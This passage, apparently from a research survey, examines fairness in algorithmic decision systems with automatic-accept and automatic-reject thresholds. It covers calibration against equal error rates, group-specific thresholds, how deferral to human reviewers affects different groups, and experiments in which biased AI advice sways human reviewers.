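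Miscalibration within a group can also cause unequal treatment. Suppose that, as in the earlier calibration example, the score is ten percentage points too low for one group and ten too high for the other, and that the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.8. Applicants from the underrated group are automatically rejected if their real chance of doing well is below 40%, and need a chance above 90% to be automatically accepted. For the overrated group, these cutoffs are 20% and 70%. An applicant with a real chance of 35% would therefore be rejected automatically if they were in the underrated group, but a recruiter would review their application if they were in the overrated group.

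*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) describes a similar case in criminal justice. Among defendants with a risk score of 8, a Black defendant has a 40% chance of being wrongly classed as a future offender, compared with 20% for a white defendant. The paper argues that this is equivalent to using accurate scores and openly detaining Black defendants at a lower score than white defendants.

The direction of miscalibration depends partly on the training data. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, studied algorithms that learn from the choices of biased people. Suppose managers have demanded more of group B in interviews, and the employer trains an algorithm on the CVs and job performance of those it hired. Group B applicants were hired only if their interviews were outstanding. The algorithm has no record of the interviews, so it attributes these employees' good performance to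 their CVs and rates new group B applicants more favourably than it would have if managers had been fair.

If the employer instead trains the algorithm to predict the managers' decisions, the algorithm learns their bias. The same can happen if the employer trains it on job performance but counts everyone the managers rejected as a failure. Rambachan and Roth assume that the performance records are unbiased.

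### Calibration against equal error rates

Even a score that is calibrated within each group usually produces different error rates across groups. Take two groups of 600 applicants. The base rate, meaning the share who would do the job well, is 50% in group C and 30% in group D. For simplicity, suppose the algorithm gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, which are calibrated in both groups. The employer accepts everyone at 0.8 and rejects everyone at 0.2.

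| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (score 0.8) | 300, of whom 240 capable | 100, of whom 80 capable |
| Rejected (score 0.2) | 300, of whom 60 capable | 500, of whom 100 capable |
| Share of capable applicants rejected | 60 of 300 (20%) | 100 of 180 (56%) |
| Share of other applicants accepted | 60 of 300 (20%) | 20 of 420 (5%) |

A capable applicant from group D is almost three times as likely to be rejected as one from group C, even though each score means the same thing in both groups. In fraud screening, honest customers from a group with more fraud would be more likely to be wrongly blocked.

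*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the conflict with Bayes' rule, which shows how new evidence changes the odds. In both groups, the ratio of capable to other applicants is 4 to 1 among those accepted. Among all applicants, it is 1 to 1 in Group C and 3 to 7 in Group D. To reach 4 to 1, the employer must therefore accept capable applicants at four times the rate of others in Group C, and at more than nine times the rate of others in Group D. Equal error rates would make these two multipliers the same, which is possible only if both groups start with the same ratio.

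In 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova published a formula linking a group's base rate to its error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with a calibrated score and two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. In this example, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives at every common threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows that even before a threshold is applied, calibrated scores generally can't have the same average in both groups among capable members and also among the other members. The only exceptions, according to *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), are equal base rates and perfect prediction.

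Human review can partly solve this problem. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, showed that an organisation can equalise the error rates among its automatic decisions by choosing which cases to defer to human reviewers. In the example, the employer could pick 240 of group C's 300 high scorers at random and send them to a recruiter. That would leave 60 high scorers and 300 low scorers, the same proportion as in group D. Among the automatic decisions, the employer would then reject 56% of capable applicants and accept 5% of those who are not capable in both groups.

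This does not help the 100 capable applicants from group D whom the employer still rejects. It only withholds automatic acceptance from 240 people in group C. The conflict still applies to the whole process, including the recruiter's decisions.

Canetti and colleagues tried the method on 5,278 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, using COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. They equalised the two error rates and the accuracy of both types of prediction across the two groups, but had to defer roughly 25% to 36% of cases. Many of those cases had very high or very low scores, which an ordinary two-threshold design would decide automatically.

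### Separate thresholds for each group

An organisation could instead use different thresholds for different groups, although the law limits this in some settings. In the example, lowering both of group B's thresholds by half a point, to −1.5 and 1.0, would give groups A and B the same rates of automatic acceptance, review and automatic rejection. The trade-off for the employer depends on why the groups' scores differed.

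If scores are biased or miscalibrated, using separate thresholds for each group can correct the error without reducing accuracy. For example, if the algorithm underrates one group by 0.1, thresholds of 0.2 and 0.7 for that group have the same effect as thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8 applied to accurate scores. Correcting the scores themselves would also work.

Equal selection rates can also improve decisions when an employer ranks people by noisy raw scores. Emelianov and colleagues proved that, for equally able groups, requiring equal rates always raises the average ability of those selected, because it replaces some lucky high scorers from the noisier group with better applicants from the other. If the employer then chooses from a shortlist after learning everyone's true ability, equal rates at the first stage can lower the quality of the final selection for some shortlist sizes, but these losses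 are much smaller than the gains at other sizes.

Lu and Smits proved that even when two groups are selected at equal rates, those selected from the group with noisier scores have an average ability equal to or lower than that of those selected from the other group. For example, if the groups' scores have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the top 10% of each group by score have average abilities of 1.57 and 1.24, respectively.

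If the scores are accurate and the gap is real, separate thresholds hurt the employer by favoring some less-qualified applicants. For example, an applicant from group B who scores 1.1 gets an automatic interview, while an applicant from group A who scores 1.4 waits for a recruiter. When scores are calibrated and each type of error does the same harm whichever applicant it involves, the thresholds that minimize total harm are the same for both groups.

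*Fairness in machine learning* argues that different base rates do not by themselves justify using different thresholds, but that a difference in how much errors hurt each group's members may. The cost calculation can include this difference. In the earlier hiring example, raising the cost of a wrong rejection from 100 to 200 would lower the automatic rejection threshold from 0.04 to 0.02.

Separate thresholds can also treat a group more harshly, depending on what they equalise. Canetti and colleagues used two thresholds per group to make each type of prediction equally accurate across groups in the COMPAS data. The resulting rule was much stricter towards Black defendants. More of them had very high scores, so a "high risk" label was more often right for them at any common threshold. Equalising the label's accuracy meant applying it to Black defendants at lower scores than to others.

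### When reviewers agree with the algorithm

Changing only the rejection threshold is a milder step, because the applicants it affects still need a human decision to advance. If the employer lowered group B's rejection threshold from −1 to −1.5, recruiters would see another 15% of group B's applicants. If recruiters passed 30% of these additional applicants, the overall impact ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.90. But these applicants have the lowest scores in the review band, so recruiters who look for the same qualities as the algorithm might pass none of them, which would leave the ratio at 0.75.

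Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, modelled shortlists with equal numbers of men and women. When fewer women apply, the algorithm must use a lower threshold for them, so the women on the shortlist have lower average scores than the men. An unbiased manager then hires the candidates who seem best. Half of the hires are women if the manager's judgements are unrelated to the algorithm's scores, but the balanced shortlist has no effect on who gets hired if the manager agrees completely with the algorithm.

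To see where real employers fall between these extremes, Parasurama and Ipeirotis used records of about 799,000 applicants to eight US technology companies. They trained one model to predict who passed the first screening and another to predict whom managers approved at the first interview. The correlation between the two sets of predicted scores averaged 0.43. They then simulated balanced shortlists for jobs in which women were a minority of applicants:

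| Jobs | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 50% | 41% |
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |

Without the balancing rule, the simulated share of women stayed at 31% throughout, so the rule achieved about half of the intended increase. The simulated managers have no gender bias, but observers who saw the share fall from 50% to 41% might still blame biased managers.

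The second opinion is also less useful when the manager and the algorithm agree more. In the model, if their judgements overlap more but each remains as accurate as before, the average quality of hires generally falls. Parasurama and Ipeirotis therefore propose a shortlist that balances men and women both in number and in how highly the manager is likely to rate them. In further simulations, this shortlist produced the largest share of women among hires, with little loss of quality.

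The evidence for that last result is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The records contained no measure of job performance, so Parasurama and Ipeirotis generated artificial quality scores. Their model of managers' decisions was also only moderately accurate, and they assumed that a balanced shortlist would not change how managers judge candidates.

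## Tests on datasets: who benefits when a model defers

Some datasets contain the right answer for every case, so researchers can let a model answer only when it is confident and count the errors it still makes in each group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues did this with five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five as the model deferred more. But the group that started with the lowest accuracy benefited less than the others, and on one dataset its accuracy fell.

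### Five datasets with a misleading shortcut

Jones and colleagues chose datasets in which some feature usually accompanies the right answer without determining it. A model can learn to use the feature as a shortcut, but it then does badly where the shortcut fails.

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Group the model usually gets wrong most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Spot blond hair in photos | Gender | Blond men |
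| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Background | Waterbirds on land |
| CheXpert-device | Find fluid around the lung in X-rays | Chest tube or other device | Patients with fluid but no device |
| CivilComments | Spot toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention it |
| MultiNLI | Judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | Words such as "never" | Unrelated pairs with such words |

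For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube. It may then miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

Each group is defined by a shortcut feature, such as sex, and the true answer, such as hair colour. Accuracy for blond men is therefore the share of blond men whom the model classifies as blond. In hiring, the equivalent is the share of a group's capable applicants whom the algorithm classifies as capable.

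On MultiNLI, when the model answered half the cases instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. Deferral cut the error rate by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three quarters in the next-worst. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On CelebA, it fell as the model deferred more, because the model was more likely to be wrong about blond men when it was more confident.

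### Why greater confidence can mean more error

Jones and colleagues explain these patterns using the margin, which is the model's confidence in an answer, made positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. For yes-or-no questions, they measure confidence as half the logarithm of the odds the model gives its answer. A 50% chance gives a confidence of 0, and an 88% chance gives about 1.

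If the model defers whenever its confidence is below 1, it answers only the examples with margins above 1, which it gets right, and those with margins below −1, which it gets wrong. Its accuracy on the examples it answers therefore depends on the relative size of these two tails.

Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1, 0.25 and −0.25:

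| Group | Share of cases | Accuracy without deferral | Share still answered | Accuracy of those answers | Wrong answers per 100 cases, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 80% | 84% | 52% | 96% | 16, then 2 |
| Weaker | 10% | 60% | 33% | 68% | 40, then 11 |
| Weakest | 10% | 40% | 33% | 32% | 60, then 23 |
| All | 100% | 77% | 48% | 89% | 23, then 5 |

Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, including the bell curve, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if at least half of the answers were right to begin with, and otherwise falls steadily. Most models get well over half of all cases right, so deferral usually raises average accuracy, even if a small group starts below 50%, as blond men did in CelebA. The theorem does not cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, where the model got more than half of the worst group right but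 the margins had a long tail of confident errors.

The last column of the table shows that a higher threshold leaves fewer wrong automatic answers in every group, since it never turns a right automatic answer into a wrong one. The number falls by 86% in the main group but only 62% in the weakest, where the remaining automatic answers are more likely to be wrong than before.

### A comparison that ignores groups

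A group that starts with more errors might gain less from deferral even when the system treats all groups alike. To test for this, Jones and colleagues built a "group-agnostic reference", which keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the real system but picks them at random, without regard to group.

In the example above, the threshold keeps 56% of all right answers and 23% of all wrong ones. If it kept the same shares in the weaker group, that group's accuracy on the kept answers would be 79%. It is 68%, because the threshold keeps 38% of the group's right answers and 26% of its wrong ones. On the real datasets, too, the worst group's accuracy was substantially lower than it would have been if the threshold had kept the same shares in every group.

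It is hard for a weaker group to keep up with the reference when a model defers. The model first defers the cases whose margins are closest to zero. If it is right more than half the time in every group but makes three times as many errors in one of them, that group needs at least three times the concentration of these borderline cases to avoid falling behind the reference as soon as deferral begins. In simulations with bell curves, Jones and colleagues found that groups rarely met this condition.

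### Repairing the model first

The harm largely disappeared when Jones and colleagues trained models to perform similarly across groups. They used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises error for whichever group currently has the highest error. Deferral then consistently raised the worst group's accuracy, at about the same rate as the reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. An employer could train a model this way only if it knew which groups its past applicants belonged to.

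Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, aimed for calibration within each group, so that a stricter threshold removes the least reliable answers in every group. They proved that each group's accuracy and precision (the share of positive answers that are right) then rise with the threshold.

Their training method fits a separate predictor for each group on top of shared features. It penalises the shared features when a group's own predictor does better than one picked at random from all the groups. This favours features that have the same meaning for everyone, a property called sufficiency. The table gives the difference in precision between two groups, averaged over all levels of coverage, in percentage points:

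| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 22.0 | 11.6 | 2.1 |
| CelebA | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| CivilComments | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| CheXpert-device | 6.4 | 8.0 | 3.1 |

The large gap on Adult is partly artificial, because Bu and colleagues removed all but 50 of the high earners of one sex to create a bias. Closing the gap lowered accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, from 93.1% to 88.7%. This average rose on the other three datasets.

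The guarantee covers groups such as men and women, but not the groups that Jones and colleagues studied, which also depend on the true answer. For example, an employer might have 1,000 applicants from one group with perfectly calibrated scores: 600 at 0.1, 250 at 0.6 and 150 at 0.9. With a single cut-off at 0.5, it accepts 285 of the 345 capable applicants, or 83%. If it sends the 250 in the middle to a recruiter, the accuracy of its automatic decisions rises from 82.5% to 90%. But it still rejects the same 60 capable applicants, so it accepts only 135 of the 195 capable applicants it decides automatically, or 69%.

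Even when scores are calibrated, applying a threshold can leave accepted people in one group more likely to have the predicted outcome than accepted people in another. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) derives the most accurate rules that avoid this using only the score and the person's group, and some of these rules decide partly at random. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) extends the approach of Bu and colleagues to numerical predictions and proves that, with sufficient features, each group's average squared error falls as the model defers more.

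### Choosing whom to defer

Other methods change which cases a model defers without changing the model itself. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021), Schreuder and Chzhen let an organisation set the deferral rate for each group and require equal rates of favourable decisions among the remaining cases, so each group gets its own review band. In *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm* (2024), Yin, Ton and colleagues choose the cases to defer by integer programming, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices under constraints. Their constraints limit the differences between groups and forbid any loss of accuracy within a group, so the method cannot equalise groups simply by making decisions worse for the better-served one.

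More recent work looks more closely at who has to wait for a human. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models tend to be less certain about groups that are rare in their training data, so deferral can add to existing disparities. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) raises a similar objection about small subgroups. Its method decides their cases using evidence from the broader groups they belong to, and defers only when the evidence rules out every consistent answer. This spares members of small subgroups some delay, but judges them partly by other people's records.

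A simple change to the confidence measure can also even out deferral, at least on some data. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that classify pictures by comparing them with text descriptions. They compared two confidence measures: the top answer's lead over the runner-up, and the strength of the top match alone. They set the thresholds so that the models would answer about 80% of cases.

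On Waterbirds, the lead left the most-deferred group with coverage 13 to 22 percentage points below average. The top match cut that gap to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On NICO++, which has photos of 60 kinds of object in six settings, the top match raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. The top match narrowed the coverage gap for two of the three models.

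Sahoo and colleagues also compared each measure with one that mixes random noise into the confidence score. Adding enough noise always equalises deferral rates across groups, because purely random deferral selects from every group at the same rate, but it also makes deferral worse at catching errors. On NICO++, the top match did no better than noise for one model and barely better or worse for the other two. A method that equalises deferral rates is therefore worth using only if it makes fewer errors than partly random deferral with the same gap in deferral rates between groups.

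The results from Jones and colleagues also suggest that the harm depends on the data. On Waterbirds, one model's error rate for the worst group was 28.1%, against 22.7% under the group-agnostic reference. On NICO++, the worst setting was not clearly worse than the reference with either measure. They chose the datasets for their strong shortcuts, so an employer can't use these results to estimate how large the effect would be in its own applications.

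### A case of nearly even deferral

Deferral was nearly even by gender in a test on data from Eedi, an online mathematics platform. *Knowing When to Defer* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) used three models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. The study set aside the most uncertain 20% of predictions, which a teacher would handle in practice. Among 1,493 students who were not in the training data, this raised accuracy by 2.3 to 3.0 points, from about 72%.

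| Students | Share of predictions deferred |
|---|---|
| By gender (female, male, unspecified) | 19–22% |
| By ability (four equal groups) | 16–23% |
| School years 5–8 | 15–18% |
| School years 9–11 | 22–29% |

Mitton and colleagues attribute the difference between school years to harder material and do not consider it unfair. That explanation is uncertain because, in the same data, one of their uncertainty measures was lower on harder questions, where the models often confidently predicted failure.

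The weakest students had the lowest deferral rate, at 16–17%. Mitton and colleagues see this as a strength of the method, since it does not refer weak students to teachers by default. But if a confident prediction of failure had consequences, such as keeping a student out of a harder course, less deferral would mean that fewer weak students got a teacher's judgement. Whether a low deferral rate is good for a group depends on what the automatic decision would have been.

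### Fraud data with simulated analysts

Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, built a test that closely resembles two-sided automation. It uses a dataset of one million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, from Feedzai, which makes fraud detection software. Models trained on this data tend to flag honest applicants aged 50 or over more often than younger ones.

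In the simplest design, the system automatically declines the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores. It sends the next highest to human analysts until they reach their capacity, which is 20% or 50% of all applications, and accepts the rest. Alves and colleagues simulated 50 analysts and tried several kinds of team. They measured fairness by dividing the lower age group's rate of wrongly declined honest applicants by the higher one's, so 1 means equal treatment:

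| Who decides the middle cases | Cost of errors | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No analysts (model decides everything) | 918 | 0.33 |
| Standard analysts | 731–742 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Analysts who lean heavily on the score | 813–816 | 0.37–0.39 |
| Analysts biased against older applicants | 712–736 | 0.19–0.23 |

With the model alone, honest applicants in the worse-treated age group were declined three times as often as other honest applicants. With standard analysts, the weighted error total fell by about a fifth, but the disparity grew slightly. With biased analysts, honest applicants in the worse-treated group were declined four to five times as often, yet the weighted error total was as low as with standard analysts or lower. The total barely reflects this harm because it counts one missed fraud as heavily as about 19 wrongly declined customers.

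Alves and colleagues also tried assigning each case to the analyst least likely to get it wrong. With a mixed team and half of the applications open to review, one version raised the ratio from 0.29 to about 0.36, but it missed more fraud. The analysts in these tests were simulated, and Alves and colleagues chose how biased to make them, so the figures don't measure how biased real analysts are. They also warn that their simulation method may exaggerate the bias.

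### The human on the other side of the threshold

Most of the other tests leave out what happens after a model defers. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) point out in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* that ordinary deferral by confidence does not model the human's errors, whereas learning to defer does.

Counting reviewers' decisions as well as automatic ones can reverse the conclusion about which groups benefit from deferral. In the bell-curve example, suppose reviewers get 20% of deferred cases wrong in every group. The total error rate falls from 16% to 12% in the main group and from 60% to 36% in the weakest. The gap shrinks from 44 points to 24, even though the automatic answers became less accurate for the weakest group. Deferral would leave the main group worse off if reviewers got more than about 28% of its deferred cases wrong, but the weakest group would be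 worse off only if they got more than about 56% of its deferred cases wrong.

Tests that include a human reviewer usually simulate that person's decisions. Madras and colleagues trained a second model to act as the reviewer, while Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who was perfect on some types of image and guessed on the rest. These simulated reviewers do not react to the mix of cases they receive, whereas a real reviewer who sees only a skewed mix of deferred cases may start to judge them differently. Alves and colleagues knew of only two public datasets with enough decisions by identifiable people to test deferral to a team, one with 4,374 chest X-rays and the other with 1,471 tweets.

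## Laboratory experiments with human reviewers

Researchers have studied how reviewers respond to cases and scores by paying people, mostly members of the public recruited online, to judge cases alongside an algorithm.

### A fact-checking experiment

The experiment closest to a two-threshold design is in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated August 2026). Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could look things up, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20. Next to each statement, they saw an estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers obtained these estimates from GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024, and calibrated them.

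In the first stage, 1,501 participants made 45,030 judgements. Agarwal and colleagues used these to measure V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the estimate x. An automatic decision is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. To maximise accuracy, the system should automate a case when this probability is higher than V(x) and otherwise give it to a person.

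| Estimated chance that the statement is true | Accuracy of an automatic decision | Accuracy of people who see the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People were more accurate than the AI when it was unsure and less accurate when it was confident. They were equally accurate at AI scores of about 0.33 and 0.69, so these are the best thresholds for this task. The AI classifies statements that score below 0.33 as false and those above 0.69 as true, and people decide the rest.

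The resulting review band is narrow. Even a statement with an estimated 70% chance of being true is automatically classified as true, because people who see the estimate make at least as many mistakes as automatic classification does.

The shape of V also determines how much of the AI's estimate reviewers should see. A system could show 0.4 and 0.6 separately, or replace both with 0.5. Showing them separately is better if the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6) is higher than V(0.5). The measured curve was approximately convex, meaning that this was roughly true for any pair of estimates and their average, so the best policy is to show reviewers the exact estimate. Participants spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated certainly true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true, but this loss of effort was too small to outweigh the benefit of the information.

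Agarwal and colleagues assume that a reviewer's accuracy depends only on the probability shown, not on how the system produced it or which cases it automated. This let them predict the accuracy of policies they had not yet tried. They then tested five policies on new participants:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its estimates | 75.1% | 74.9% |
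| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its estimates | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact estimates | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without the estimates | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The best policy was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than having reviewers decide every case with the exact estimates, and it cut the time they spent by more than half. It was also more accurate than the AI alone, which got 73.3% right. But showing reviewers the estimates for the cases they still decided raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Those estimates all lay between 0.33 and 0.69, so they were not very informative.

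When people made all the decisions, the estimates raised accuracy by 3.5 points. Estimates rounded to three values worked as well as exact ones, which suggests that red, amber and green labels need not make reviewers less accurate.

Automation helped in this experiment because participants trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. A reviewer who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI's estimate, so automation would add nothing. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting participants' overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would add only 0.1.

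### The same reviewers with a newer model

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. They combined the new model's estimates for 5,000 statements with the V(x) they had measured in 2024, and ran no new experiment with people.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
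| Accuracy if people decide everything and see its estimates | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy if AI decides confident cases and people decide the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements people decide under the last policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the newer model, people would still decide roughly one in seven statements, but their help would raise accuracy by less than half a point. Most of those statements have estimates close to one of the thresholds, where people are barely more accurate than the AI. Requiring a person to make every decision would lower accuracy by more than three points.

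Web search does not fully explain the change. Without it, the newer model scored 80.4% alone and 81.1% with human help. The model may also be more accurate than these scores indicate, because when Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of its apparent errors, they found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

### How thresholds change reviewers' accuracy

Changing the thresholds changes which cases reviewers see, which can affect their judgments. Methods that learn when to defer to a reviewer often ignore this possibility. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first checked which cases such methods defer. In a set of chest X-rays, 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When three methods each deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

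The same happened when Pesenti and colleagues removed many examples of one type of galaxy from a model's training data. With two of the methods, that type's share of deferred cases rose from about half to about 90%. With the third, it rose from 46% to 67%.

In one experiment, 226 online participants each classified 150 galaxy photos as smooth or not smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each type, while the others saw either 90% smooth or 90% not smooth. All the photos came from the same two pools, and participants got no feedback on their answers.

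| Share of smooth galaxies | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on other galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | about 65% |
| 50% | 72% | about 78% |
| 90% | 62% | 86% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the groups' overall averages. Participants did worst on whichever type they saw most often. Researchers usually find the opposite in baggage screening and mammography, where people tend to miss rare targets.

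Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants, like students in a multiple-choice exam, distrusted a long run of the same answer. After many smooth galaxies in a row, a participant may feel that a different answer is due. In the two lopsided groups, participants who changed their answer after a longer run were more likely to be wrong. That analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is less certain than the fall in accuracy.

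This undermines the assumption that reviewers' error rates stay fixed when the thresholds move. An organisation might test its reviewers on a balanced sample, get the results in the middle row, and then send them 1,000 cases, 900 of them smooth. It would expect about 726 correct answers, but if the reviewers reacted like the participants, it would get about 644.

The same problem affects the earlier insurance example, in which reviewers missed 20% of frauds and blocked 10% of honest claims. The best thresholds depended on those rates, but moving the thresholds changes the mix of honest and fraudulent claims under review, which may change the rates. If most claims under review were honest, for example, reviewers who expected a more even mix might block too many. The insurer would have to measure the rates again each time it moved the thresholds.

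Telling reviewers what mix of cases to expect might help, as Pesenti and colleagues suggest. In the fact-checking experiment, people who decided the uncertain cases without individual estimates knew that 57% of those statements were true, and their accuracy was close to the prediction. But a 57–43 mix is nearly balanced, so this result does not show that telling reviewers the mix would help when it is 90–10.

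### When a reviewer reverses an algorithm's effect on fairness

Organisations often leave gender or ethnicity out of a score to make it fairer. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) showed that this can make the final decisions less fair when the person making them has biased beliefs.

For example, suppose two groups of applicants have the same qualifications and their average performance differs by 2 points, but a manager believes it differs by 10. The manager can learn from a prediction that ignores group how well such applicants perform on average, but not how much the groups differ, so the manager still rates them 10 points apart. Separate predictions for each group correct part of the mistake. If the manager gives them the same weight as the original belief, the gap in ratings falls to 6 points.

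| Prediction | Gap if the algorithm decides | Gap if the manager decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores group | 0 points | 10 points |
| Uses group | 2 points | 6 points |

Gillis and colleagues proved that this reversal occurs more generally when there is enough training data and the decision-maker overestimates a real difference, unless no amount of data would change the decision-maker's belief.

A two-threshold system uses its score in both ways, so leaving group membership out of the score could reduce the gap between groups in automatic decisions without reducing a reviewer's bias in the review band.

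In the accompanying experiment, 1,241 online participants made 14,248 guesses about how people had done on a maths test. They saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, and the average score of a comparison group. For some participants this average combined men and women, and for others it covered only the test-taker's own gender. Although women had done better overall, participants who saw combined averages rated them lower than men, while those who saw separate averages rated men and women about equally.

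These results, which Gillis and colleagues call preliminary, fit the theory only partly. Among men and women of similar age and education, participants with combined averages rated the two genders about equally, while participants with separate averages rated women higher. The original gap therefore seems to come from misunderstanding how education and age relate to scores for each gender, rather than from believing that women do worse than similar men.

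An earlier experiment had found bias in how people respond to a score. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked 1,156 online participants to estimate the chance that defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again before it. Another 732 estimated the chance that borrowers would default. Only some participants saw an algorithm's estimate.

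The algorithm's advice improved people's predictions of defendants' behaviour, but the algorithm alone was still more accurate. On a scale where 1 is perfect, participants scored 0.750 without advice and 0.774 with it, while the algorithm scored 0.803. Participants also could not tell how accurate they or the algorithm had been.

The algorithm did not use race, but participants could see each defendant's race. When the algorithm rated a defendant as riskier than people without its advice did, participants who saw its estimate moved about 50% of the way towards it for Black defendants and only 12% of the way for white defendants. This difference fell from 38 percentage points to 7 when participants were asked to make their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, which also gave the most accurate predictions. An employer could try this by hiding the score until a recruiter has recorded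 a first opinion.

### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or loan.

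The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already done a set of sums and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more. They worked in one of three conditions:

- 460 had no AI advice.
- 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

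The professionals knew which kind of AI was advising them, but they were no more likely to follow the fair one than the other. They followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice.

The AI's advice still affected whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI they favoured neither gender, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

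Biased advice had a much larger effect in a University of Washington study of résumé screening. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people complete 1,526 scenarios. Participants had four minutes per scenario to choose three of five candidates for interview. The candidates were all men, and the researchers had matched the work histories of white and non-white candidates for quality. They assigned each participant one scenario without AI advice, one with unbiased simulated recommendations, and two with recommendations that favoured one racial group, moderately in one and severely in the other.

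People chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the AI was severely biased, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time, whether its bias matched or contradicted common stereotypes about race and status. The recommendations still influenced some people who thought they were poor or unimportant.

Reviewers could become 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit those stereotypes if they took an implicit association test before screening résumés. The test uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations. The increase is modest compared with the effect of the severely biased advice.

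### Too much trust or too little

The 55% and 90% figures measure different things, so they are not a direct comparison of how much the two groups trusted AI. The tasks also differed. The professionals saw applicants who varied in age, education, income and interview score, which gave them reasons to disagree with the AI. In the résumé study, the candidates were about equally good, so reviewers could use the AI's recommendation to choose between them.

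The résumé study's 90% figure is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears, because little in the matched résumés contradicted the AI. But review bands may contain many similarly close choices. If they do, a biased recommendation could have a large effect without any reviewer making an obvious mistake.

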